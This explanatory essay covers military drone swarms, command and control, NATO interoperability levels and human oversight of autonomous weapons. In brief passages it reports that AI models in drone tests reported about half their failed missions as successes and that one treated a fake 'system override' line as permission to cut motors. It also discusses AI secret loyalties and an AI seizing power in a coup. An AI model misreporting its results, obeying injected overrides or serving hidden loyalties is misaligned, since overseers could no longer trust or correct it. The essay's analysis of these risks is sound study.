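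A central program can use information from the whole group at once, so it can find the best overall division of work, which machines that communicate only with their neighbours may miss. Engineers can also combine the two arrangements. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues studied a network of vehicles that planned its own tasks while a person set the goals. They kept the person because automated planners are fast but prone to fail when something unexpected happens.

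### Three drones bid for three tasks

Machines can divide tasks without a central controller by holding an auction. Suppose drones A, B and C have to photograph a bridge, a farm and a crossroads. Each drone calculates how many minutes it would need to reach each place.

| Drone | Bridge | Farm | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In the simplest version, the lowest bid for a task wins it:

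1. Each drone broadcasts a bid for the place it can reach soonest. A bids 2 for the bridge, B bids 3 for the bridge, and C bids 5 for the crossroads.
2. Every drone keeps its own list of the best bids and applies the same rule to it. All three lists now give the bridge to A and the crossroads to C.
3. B has no task, so it bids for the only one left. It wins the farm with a bid of 8.

The drones need no auctioneer because they all apply the same rule to the same lists and so get the same result. A bid contains only a drone's number, a task's number and a time, so it fits in a few dozen bytes and can be sent over a link too slow for video.

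However, the result is poor. The three flights take 15 minutes in total, and the last photograph arrives after 8 minutes. If A took the farm and B took the bridge, the total would be 11 minutes and the last photograph would arrive after 5. Taking the bridge saved A one minute but added five minutes to B's flight time.

Prices can fix this. Each task starts with a price of zero, and each drone looks for the task with the lowest sum of flight time and price. When it bids, it raises the price by the difference between its best and second-best options, plus a small step (0.25 here) that prevents endless ties:

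1. A prefers the bridge at 2 to the farm at 3, so it raises the price of the bridge by 1.25 and holds it.
2. For B, the bridge now costs 3 + 1.25 = 4.25, which is still much better than the farm at 8. B raises the bridge's price by another 4, to 5.25, and takes it from A.
3. For A, the bridge now costs 2 + 5.25 = 7.25, so A takes the farm at 3 and raises its price to 4.5.
4. C takes the crossroads at 5, because the bridge and the farm would cost it 12.25 and 10.5.

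Every drone now has a task, and the total flight time is 11 minutes. The price gave A a measure of how much B needed the bridge, although neither drone received the other's full list of flight times.

A broken link can still leave a task undone. If B can't receive A's messages in the simple auction, both fly to the bridge and no drone photographs the farm until A and B reconnect. Losing a drone is easier to handle. If A crashes, its regular messages stop, and the other two can auction its task again.

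Whoever writes the software also decides which factors it considers. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, note that planning algorithms typically consider only the variables that their designers identified beforehand, with fixed weights. If the designers included only time, a drone bidding for a task at a farm will make the same bid whether or not there is an anti-aircraft gun beside it.

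### Whether a bidding swarm has one decision-maker

In the simple auction, software selected B for the farm, although no person or central program picked it. Each drone only reported its flight times and followed a rule. An election also has a result that no single voter determines, so it seems wrong to say that the swarm has no decision-maker, unless every choice has to happen in a single place.

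It is more plausible that there are three decision-makers, because each drone has its own processor and sensor readings, and if two of them crash, the third can still choose among the tasks. But we could copy all nine flight times onto one laptop, run the same rule, and get the same three assignments. Only the location of the arithmetic would change. By that reasoning, the swarm has one decision-maker that runs in three places.

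It seems better to count the drones as one decision-maker as long as they share both the rule and the data. When the link breaks, they no longer share the data, and two halves of a swarm can make incompatible plans for the same bridge. There are then two decision-makers, even though the software is the same. Different rules would have a similar effect. If drone A belonged to an ally whose software added ten minutes to every bid for a dangerous task, to protect the ally's own aircraft, A would have an aim that B and C don't. The number of decision-makers therefore depends more on what the machines share than on how many computers there are.

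Stopping a swarm might still require shutting down each drone separately, because the others keep bidding after one is shut down, but a single change to their shared rule is enough to correct the swarm if it reaches every copy.

### What armies and companies have shown

On 15 October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four driverless ground vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The test began with a simulated alert from satellite imagery. An operator assigned the mission, and the lead vehicle drove up a track until it detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. Three of the vehicles carried a drone, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* ("Four DARPA autonomous vehicles search for targets alone at Fort Knox"),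 which draws on the US Army's account.

The vehicles drove, searched and tracked by themselves, and sent each detection to a person as a cropped image. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that a human operator had to approve any engagement. About two dozen military and government visitors watched the demonstration, so there is little reason to doubt that it took place. But it was a single demonstration, described by the organisations that ran it. Several operators monitored the four vehicles from a control room, so we can learn almost nothing about fan-out from the demonstration. DARPA planned another test, with soldiers, for December.

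A trial of LUCAS drones would test fan-out more directly. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136, and it costs about $35,000. In May the Pentagon chose Hivemind to coordinate the drones, and a demonstration of ten or more under one operator is planned for the second half of 2026, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software* (2026). If air defences destroy some, the survivors are supposed to reroute immediately.

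Shield AI (2026) promised the demonstration for the autumn. The Pentagon was more cautious, and an official quoted in Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* described only an "initial step to integrate and assess" the software. In mid-October the drones could not yet swarm, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army models LUCAS one-way attack drones against A2/AD*.

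Breaking Defense reports that the operator is meant to control every decision to strike. The formula's assumption about queues could fail here, because drones that attack together need approval at the same time. If each approval takes 15 seconds, the operator can't start on the tenth drone until 135 seconds after the first request. At 150 kilometres an hour, that drone will have flown 5.6 kilometres by then.

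Shield AI has shown Hivemind on several other kinds of machine:

- On 26 October, US Air Force combat drones flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. UA.News notes that the company didn't give the number of aircraft.
- Off Taiwan, a group of drone boats identified and escorted a vessel, according to TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* (August 2026).
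- At Portsmouth in England, two boats searched the port together and classified a "vessel of interest", according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s Hivemind Used In Autonomous USV Teaming In U.K. Demo*.

These accounts rely on information from the company. They make it credible that one program can run on aircraft and boats, but they don't include failure rates or a comparison with human crews.

A larger group isn't necessarily a better test. On 12 November the US Army launched 18 drones from a driverless vehicle at Grafenwoehr, Germany, and they attacked a target autonomously, according to TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze*. This would be impressive distributed control if the drones divided the attack among themselves, but closer to a drone light show if each flew a route loaded before launch. In a light show, hundreds of aircraft keep formation without making any decisions.

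The same doubt applies to a claim by Chinese state media that one command vehicle can direct nearly a hundred drones. The claim comes from an interested party and leaves open how much the drones decide for themselves and how they would cope with jamming.

Ukrainian units have used much smaller groups of drones in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, more than a hundred times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. People chose the target area, and the drones determined which of them would strike and when. The report's sources were largely people who make or use the software. Even so, three drones dividing up an attack in combat are better evidence of coordination than a hundred drones in an exercise.

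### The same mistake in every machine

Identical copies of a neural network give the same output for the same picture. If ten drones carry copies of a recognition program that mistakes a red tractor for the red lorry, all ten will accept the tractor, at least from similar angles. Machines with different software can also share an error if they have a central planner. If the planner measures altitude from the wrong reference level, it will send all forty of its drones to the wrong heights.

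Suppose each of ten drones has a 5 percent chance of choosing the wrong target on a mission. On average, half a drone per mission goes wrong, whether or not the errors have a common cause. What changes is how they cluster:

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with no error | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| Missions in which all ten drones are wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

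Most real fleets would fall between these columns. If n is the number of machines, p is the chance that each one errs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the number of wrong machines is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the ten drones, this is 0.475 when ρ is 0 and 4.75 when ρ is 1. Different viewing angles and sensors lower ρ, while shared software and orders raise it.

A fleet with a shared fault can look more reliable in testing than one whose drones err independently. If the fault sends every drone to the wrong place in one mission out of twenty, ten trial missions still have a 60 percent chance of going perfectly. Voting among the drones doesn't help much. With three drones that each err independently 5 percent of the time, a majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time, but when they share the fault, all three vote for the same wrong answer 5 percent of the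 time.

Auctions protect a swarm against losing its central controller, but not against a fault in the bidding rule, because every drone uses the same rule. Auctions also let a local fault spread. If a broken sensor makes drone C bid zero minutes for every task, C wins whichever task it bids for first, and the other drones have to change their plans because of a false bid.

Different military machines increasingly share the same software. DARPA designed RACER, the driving software used in the Fort Knox vehicles, to work on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors (Shortridge, 2026, *RACER's Finish Line*). Hivemind runs on boats and aircraft. According to UA.News, Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Such an update could correct a mistake across the whole fleet by morning, which retraining human pilots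 could not do, but it could also introduce a new mistake across the fleet just as quickly.

Language models at the top of the chain add another source of error that all the machines share. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes a system in which a model turns one spoken order into commands for all the drones the operator has selected, and another program gives each drone its own position at the destination. The system would validate the commands, but if the model misunderstood the order, its commands could still pass validation and send the same error to every selected drone. The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge seeks software to do the same job as this system.

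People also share errors. A wrong coordinate in a briefing can mislead a whole squadron, though any one of twenty pilots might notice that the building described as a barracks has a playground. A fleet can recover some of the variety found among pilots by running different software on some machines, or by withholding each update from a few machines until the others have flown with it. Both methods cost money and make coordination harder, and software from separate teams may still make the same mistakes if it was trained on the same images.

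## The chain of control: who can give orders and who may

People tend to say "in control" for three different things: being able to make a machine act, being entitled to, and having to answer for the result. An engineer who can update a whole fleet overnight can change what every machine in it does, even if nobody has put that engineer in charge of anything.

A person or program has control of a machine if the machine follows that person's or program's signals. A person has command if the rules of an army, company or household entitle them to give the order. Responsibility lies with whoever has to answer to a superior, a court or the public for what the machine does. A thief driving a stolen lorry has control of it. The haulage firm's manager can't turn the lorry round but still has command, because the theft transferred no right to give orders. The thief will have to answer for the theft,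 and the manager may have to answer for leaving the keys in the cab.

Anyone can check who has control of a machine by sending it a signal and watching what it does, but no test of the machine can establish who has command, meaning the right to give it orders, because that right depends on rules kept elsewhere.

The military term "command and control" covers both the ability to give orders and the right to give them. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses the Pentagon's definition, the exercise of authority and direction "by a properly designated commander" over forces. An outsider who hijacks a drone doesn't exercise command and control in this sense, however well the drone responds. An AI decision-maker is an awkward case because it may have complete control of a machine, but only the authority delegated by the person who gave it the task.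 Legal responsibility for the result is a matter for the law on weapons.

### From the commander to the motor

An order passes through at least three hand-offs between a commander and the machine's moving parts. The table shows what happens at each hand-off in a typical system.

| Hand-off | What the sender delegates | What the receiver can refuse | What comes back | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
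| Commander to AI decision-maker | The choice of machines, routes and timing | Orders that its training or rules forbid | Progress, results, questions | The commander, a superior, or whoever runs the software |
| AI decision-maker to platform controller | Balance, and holding a course | Commands outside its limits, or from a sender without permission | Position, faults, tasks it can't do | The AI, another authorised station, or a person with a separate radio |
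| Platform controller to effector | Turning a number into current, or into the release of a load | Nothing, unless a safety catch blocks it | Motor speed or a release signal, and sometimes nothing | The controller, or anyone who can cut the power |

The commander delegates the most, because the first hand-off includes judgement. In NDTV's *Should Machines Decide Who Lives And Dies In A War?*, David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, described how a commander might limit this hand-off by setting specific criteria for a target, such as how certain the identification must be, and trusting people to apply them. He argued that a commander who can trust people with such criteria could also trust machines with some tasks, but added that human judgement can never be taken out.

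Armies have long delegated to people in this way. Simonetti and Tripodi trace the practice to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave his commanders general directives and left the details to them. The German army later trained junior leaders to use their own judgement, an approach now known as mission command. It depends on officers who share years of training and know what their superior would want. An AI decision-maker could take the subordinate's place, but it would need another way to learn what the commander would want.

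Simonetti and Tripodi, by contrast, expect technology to centralize control. When a distant headquarters sees what the squad sees, its commander can go from giving general guidance to directing each soldier, bypassing the officer in charge. To do the same with a drone, a minister's office would need only a link and the right permissions, and the drone's own commander might learn of the order by watching the drone turn. They argue from doctrine and history, and don't count how often leaders bypass their officers.

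An order can be refused at more than one hand-off. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, someone who wanted a flight outside the permitted area would have had to get past both the model and the server. At the last hand-off, there is usually no person or system left to refuse.

### NATO's five levels of control

Allies who lend each other drones have to spell out exactly what the borrower may control. NATO's rules for this are in STANAG 4586, a standardisation agreement on the messages that pass between control stations and unmanned aircraft. The details here come from a draft of its third edition, which is older than NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017), so individual messages may have changed. In the draft, NATO defines five levels of interoperability:

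| Level | What a control station can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's sensor data through someone else | A unit that gets the video from headquarters |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the aircraft | A unit with its own receiver |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | A sensor operator |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except at launch and recovery | A pilot on another continent |
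| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | A crew beside the runway |

The levels are independent, so a higher level does not necessarily include the ones below it. A station with level 4 can fly the aircraft without being able to turn its camera, and one with only level 3 can turn the camera but not change course. If the aircraft has several payloads, different stations can control them. NATO's definition of a payload includes sensors, weapons and pamphlets. In principle, therefore, one station could fly an aircraft while another controlled what it dropped, so no single station would control the whole drone.

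The agreement covers control and leaves command to the member states. NATO notes that levels 3 to 5 depend on a plan that allows a unit other than the aircraft's own to operate it. But the agreement doesn't set out that plan or say how skilled the operators must be. Two allies could comply fully with it and still disagree about which of them was entitled to send the drone over a border.

An aircraft that complies with the draft can also report to the station what it can't do. To request a photograph of a bridge after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9, for example, the station sends the task and then each condition separately. The aircraft's software replies to each condition, so if the task won't happen, the operator can see which condition prevented it. If circumstances change in flight, the software sends a new reply. A reply that the aircraft can't reach the bridge in time reports an inability,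 which is different from a refusal. The exchange includes no check on whether anyone should be photographing the bridge.

Important messages also need a receipt, because the standard's transmission method doesn't guarantee delivery. A receipt doesn't show that the aircraft has carried out the order, and neither did the server's "success" messages in the drone tests.

### Passing an aircraft from one station to another

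NATO's draft defines this process in two ways. A "handover" passes control of an aircraft, a payload or a data link from one control station to another, whereas an "aircraft handover" transfers control from one controlling authority to another. The first definition concerns signals, while the second comes close to describing a transfer of command. The distinction doesn't matter in an ordinary handover because the signals and the authority are transferred together.

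The Reaper is a good example. A crew near the runway takes off and then hands the aircraft to a crew who may be thousands of kilometres away. That crew flies the mission and hands it back for landing. In NATO's terms, the runway crew needs level 5 and the distant crew needs levels 3 and 4. In outline, a handover between two stations that follow the standard would go like this:

1. The two crews agree on the time, and the receiving crew checks the route, the fuel and the lost-link plan.
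2. The receiving station identifies itself and asks for authorisation at particular levels.
3. A software module that translates between the station and the aircraft grants or denies the request. Without an authorised connection, the station can't send flight commands.
4. The radio link moves to the new station, and the systems report the status of the handover.
5. The first station gives up its levels, though it may go on monitoring.

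During a handover, if the first station releases control before the second has a working link, nobody has control, and the aircraft falls back on its lost-link behaviour. If both stations keep control, the aircraft may receive orders to turn left and right within the same second. NATO recommends that whoever has level 4 or 5 should also control at least one of the aircraft's radio terminals, because otherwise a crew might be flying an aircraft whose link somebody else could switch off.

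The same idea can extend beyond aircraft. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* describes INTERACT, a project that proposed common standards so that one control station could use several unmanned platforms and hand them over to other stations.

The receiving station could also be an AI decision-maker, since a program can send the same messages as a crew. Someone would still have to decide whether the program was entitled to the levels it requested, because the module can only check a credential.

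### When one AI gives orders to another

In October 2026 Petraeus predicted that within four years armies would have "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems" and AI agents working as staff officers. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) describes his idea of a network in which autonomous sensors report to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement.

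Petraeus gave NDTV an example from air defence. One AI agent monitors a combined picture from radars and acoustic sensors and tracks which interceptors are available. When an enemy drone approaches, the agent decides to launch an interceptor, which then finds and attacks the drone by itself. A person watches the whole system but no longer takes part in each decision. The armed forces' stated position is more conservative. TechSpot reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people will "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when.

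These are forecasts by an experienced commander, with no trial results to support them. But the basic structure already exists in Scout AI's Fury system. Petraeus's forecasts add the agent's authority to start an engagement.

Every extra program in the chain is another chance for an order's meaning to be changed. Petraeus gave "95 per cent certain, no civilians" as an example of a criterion for a strike. A careful officer might take this to require 95 percent certainty about the target and no civilians at all. A program could pass it on as requiring 95 percent certainty both about the target and that no civilians are present. Over 20 strikes made at exactly 95 percent certainty, the second version would allow about one in which civilians were present.

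A small calculation shows how such changes add up. Let q be the chance that one hand-off preserves everything the commander meant, and n the number of hand-offs. If the hand-offs fail independently, and no later program repairs an earlier mistake, then

P(order arrives intact) = qⁿ

The values of q below are invented to show the effect.

| Chance of preserving the order at each hand-off | After 1 | After 3 | After 6 |
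|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 73 percent | 53 percent |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent | 94 percent |

In a chain of six hand-offs, each must succeed about 99.1 percent of the time for the whole chain to be as reliable as a single hand-off that succeeds 95 percent of the time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all six programs are copies of one model, a sentence that the first interprets correctly will probably be interpreted correctly by the others too. In the extreme case, they all misinterpret the same one order in twenty, and 95 percent of orders arrive intact instead of 74. But no program further down the chain will detect the mistake, because each would have made it too.

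Reading the order back would help. Suppose each program describes its plan to the sender, and the sender catches and corrects half of the mistakes. The failure rate at each hand-off then falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and 86 percent of orders are still correct after six hand-offs. Half may be a reasonable guess, since the models in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests reported about half of their failed missions as successes. Those failures were in flying the mission, though, and misunderstood orders might be harder to catch.

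A simpler remedy is to send the commander's original words along with every order derived from them. The last program can then compare its task with what the commander wrote, instead of relying on the fifth paraphrase. Armies do something similar when a written order includes the intent of the commander two levels up. Sending the original words wouldn't have cleared up the phrase about civilians, which was ambiguous from the start.

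A chain of programs also makes authority harder to trace. A digital signature can prove that an order came from the AI staff officer, but not that any person wanted it. Suppose a commander authorises the staff officer only to launch interceptors, but the staff officer asks another program to strike the place where the enemy drones took off. The signature on that request would be valid even though the staff officer had no right to make it. To catch this, the second program has to check what the commander originally authorised and follow a rule that no program can pass on more authority than it received. That rule should be in ordinary code, because one model treated Ramos Silva and Burke's fake "system override", a line of text, as permission to cut the motors.

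### A captured drone and a fleet of robot dogs

The people authorized to command a machine can lose control of it by accident or theft. In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, apparently almost undamaged. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it in flight and landed it. American officials said its operators had lost control, and blamed a malfunction. President Barack Obama asked for the aircraft back, and Iran refused.

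By Iran's account, Iran took control of the drone but the United States kept command, because the takeover gave no Iranian officer the right to give orders to an American aircraft. By the American account, nobody controlled the drone when it came down, and Iran only gained possession of it. The United States remained responsible in both accounts, and Iran complained to the United Nations about the flight.

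No public evidence has settled the dispute. The drone's condition fits a controlled landing, but an aircraft that came down by itself on flat ground might look much the same. Iran's first reports said it had shot the drone down, which makes its later claim of a hijacking less convincing, but American officials also had strong reason to prefer a malfunction as the explanation. Having the drone was valuable to Iran either way. Iran later displayed aircraft that it described as copies, and Israeli officials said that an Iranian drone they shot down in 2018 was based on the RQ-170.

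NATO's draft includes a command that makes an aircraft erase its encryption keys, presumably for emergencies like this. The command works only if the aircraft still receives and follows its owner's commands, which is an argument for having the aircraft erase the keys automatically under conditions the owner sets before take-off.

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, had a remote-access service that the company had not told buyers about. Outsiders could use it to look through a robot's cameras and control its movements. Some of the robots belonged to universities. Unitree acknowledged the problem and shut the service down, so the main facts are undisputed, unlike those of the RQ-170 case.

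The owners never lost command of their robots, but this didn't protect them, because a robot dog accepts commands from any outsider who has the same access as its owner. A single weakness also exposed every Go1 connected to the service, whereas Iran acquired only one aircraft. Software shared by a fleet can therefore give an intruder control of every machine in it, just as it can spread a mistake to all of them.

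### Machines that cannot refuse

An intruder has control without command. A more worrying possibility is that a few people who already have some authority could use obedient machines to do what soldiers would not. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute for AI strategy, and discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. The part of their argument that concerns machines can be put in five lines:

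1. To use force on a large scale, a leader needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and this limits what a few people can do.
3. Machines that obey whoever controls them can replace those people.
4. A few people can get control of enough of these machines.
5. Therefore, a few people could use force on a large scale alone.

The first premise has been true of every army so far, but the second is true only some of the time. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the army replaced him and the troops went in. Refusal seems to matter most when many people refuse together or the leader can't find replacements in time.

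This weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Even an unreliable check makes a leader hesitate, because nobody knows beforehand which units will obey. Machines that always obey remove that uncertainty.

The third premise is false today. Ukraine's small strike drones still need crews, and somebody has to load, charge and repair every ground robot. A coup also involves arresting ministers, holding buildings and keeping the electricity on. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that doesn't exist yet, which would be more broadly capable than people and would let leaders replace officials as well as soldiers.

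Mechanics could still act as a safeguard by refusing to charge the batteries, but only if they know what the machines will be used for. A soldier who is told to fire on a crowd knows what the order is, whereas a mechanic who charges forty drones in the morning may have no idea where they will fly that afternoon. Automation could therefore weaken the check that people provide by refusing orders long before it removes the last person, by leaving only people who never see the order.

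Armies also have a reason to automate that is unrelated to coups. Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan argue that a side that waits for human approval of every move is bound to lose, according to Sözcü's *Eski CIA başkanı, 2030'da bizi nelerin beklediğini açıkladı* ("Former CIA head explains what awaits us in 2030"). If they are right, governments will take people out of the chain of control to act faster, which will also remove the chance that someone will refuse an order.

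One reply to the third premise is that engineers can build machines that refuse orders. Language models already refuse some, and an army could add fixed rules to the drones themselves, such as a ban on flying armed over its own capital. But anyone who can rewrite the rules can remove them. A machine that wrongly refuses a lawful order may also get people killed, and an enemy could try to provoke such refusals. Requiring a second authorisation from a separate institution for a short list of orders seems more practical than giving every drone a general ability to judge what is legal.

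The fourth premise depends on how governments organise their forces. If the army, the police and the coastguard buy from separate suppliers and hold their own keys, a plotter has to win over all three. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers for this reason. NATO's levels show that dividing control within one aircraft is ordinary engineering, so a government could put the flying and the weapons under different organisations. But the current trend is towards more shared software, and a single American command is planned to supply all the services.

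The few people in control might also be programmers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of secret loyalties, where the developers of an AI system train it to obey them while it appears to serve the state. The developers would then control the machines, even though the president and the generals were formally in command. Such military robots could pass every test before delivery and later turn against the state. The paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, but an audit can miss one that a skilled developer has tried to hide.

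The word "alone" in the conclusion is open to a different objection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who replace people with AI have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotters will have given it an ideal opportunity to take power for itself. That risk is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else much, because the population would still face machines it can't stop.

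The argument fails for armies in 2026 because its third premise doesn't hold. It gets stronger as software takes over more jobs, and governments have the most influence over the fourth premise while they are still deciding what to buy and who will control it.

The argument also applies without a coup. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that political leaders who can direct a battle from a distance will bypass the staff who are supposed to advise them, and may start preventive wars "not because they must but because they can". Such a leader would lawfully command every machine involved, but no officer would be there to question the decision.

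## Where a person can still intervene

An officer can question a leader's order only if the order arrives while there is still time to change it. Armed forces use three labels for a person's role in a machine's attack. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it chooses a target and attacks without human input.

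The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are inexact. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop them because a person's position depends on where someone draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver, who still steers, is in the loop if it covers the whole task of driving, but only on the loop if it covers just the control of speed. Experts disagree in the same way about a fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft by "calling plays". Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

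It is more useful to name the step at which the person stands. The table does this for an attack on a truck.

| Step | What a person can still change | What earlier steps have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the order | The purpose, the area, the kinds of target | Nothing |
| Reviewing the plan | The route, the machines, the weapons | The purpose |
| Approving the target | Whether to attack this truck | Which trucks the software proposed |
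| Releasing the weapon | Whether to attack now | The target, unless the person looks again |
| Watching the final approach | Whether to break off, if the link works | Nearly everything else |

A person at any of these steps could count as a human in the loop. In Scout AI's test of Fury, for example, a commander who approved the plan and then let the system run would have been in the loop only at the second step.

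### What an approval needs

A person at the right step must also have something to contribute to the decision. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop but doesn't affect which targets the machine attacks.

A person's approval seems to count as control only when they have enough time to think, information from outside the system that made the proposal, an understanding of what the system is doing, and the power to stop it. DiNapoli compares four organisations' definitions of "meaningful human control", which between them include most of these conditions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control requires enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires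 informed decisions and trained operators, but is the only one of the four that does not require an ability to intervene. All four require some kind of information or awareness, but none explicitly requires information from outside the system.

That omission matters because the information a reviewer sees affects how many errors they can catch. Suppose software proposes the wrong target 5 percent of the time. A reviewer whose separate source exposes 80 percent of those errors would cut that rate to 1 percent. A reviewer who sees only the software's own cropped image and confidence score might leave it close to 5 percent.

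The power to intervene is also of little use to people who do not understand what the machine is doing. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Steering control had moved from one console to another without the crew realising. They could still steer the ship, but for some crucial minutes they did not know which console had control. DiNapoli notes that the Navy blamed the crew, while federal investigators found that the touch-screen system's design had made the crew's errors more likely.

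### Three minutes in Morocco

The American-led exercise African Lion 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge an approval. Officers in Agadir used Maven, a Palantir system that sorts battlefield data and helps choose targets, to direct a mock battle hundreds of miles away in the Moroccan desert. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that his team took three minutes to make a decision that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. At the end, a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire.

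People in the drill could still stop the guns from firing, because they operated the guns themselves and headquarters could have cancelled the order by radio until the guns fired. It is harder to assess whether the person who approved the decision had enough time. The whole decision took three minutes, so the approver had less than that. The approver may have had as long to think as before if the software saved time by finding and sorting data, but the approval was weaker if the saving came partly from shorter deliberation. Leonguerrero didn't break down the time saved, and his figure for five years ago was an estimate.

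Someone hundreds of miles away also has limited information, since they probably saw the target largely through the system that helped select it. In an exercise, a wrong answer has no real consequences.

An AI can pick the target while a person remotely drives the machine, as when a program such as Gospel proposes a building and a pilot flies a drone to it. The pilot has a live camera and the minutes of the flight to think, and can turn away until just before impact. In these respects, the pilot is better placed to intervene than someone approving targets at headquarters.

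A pilot who sees children in the yard can break off, but this arrangement does little to protect against bad intelligence. If the software picked the building because of an intercepted phone call, the camera can't show whether the program interpreted the call correctly. Seeing an ordinary building tells the pilot almost nothing about whether it is the right one.

The ULTRA, an armed vehicle from the American start-up Overland AI, reversed the roles at the same exercise. It drives itself to a point that an operator selects on a laptop, while a person remotely fires its machine gun. The army might lose a vehicle to a driving error, but a person still decides whether to shoot. An Overland AI director told CBS News that the gun could technically be automated too, so keeping a person in control of it is a policy choice.

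### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A person can meet every formal condition for intervening and still approve whatever appears on the screen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

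In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public in nine countries. The members of the public were respondents to an earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

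In most test rounds, people gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came at random from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds and the public in 11.6 percent. The summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but on either count the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets switched more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

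The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. That total seems to include trials in which the AI was right, so they probably accepted more than 9 percent of the wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at the task. During practice, with no time limit, they were right 77 percent of the time. The public was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, since there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so doing so is hardly a bias. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them.

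The experiment is a better guide to quick judgements about pictures than to a night shift in a control room, because ten test rounds are too few for boredom to set in. If a program makes one mistake in 200 proposals and an operator reviews 50 in a shift, the operator will see a mistake about once every four shifts, after approving a long run of correct proposals. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore weaken the human check, although the total number of mistakes might still fall.

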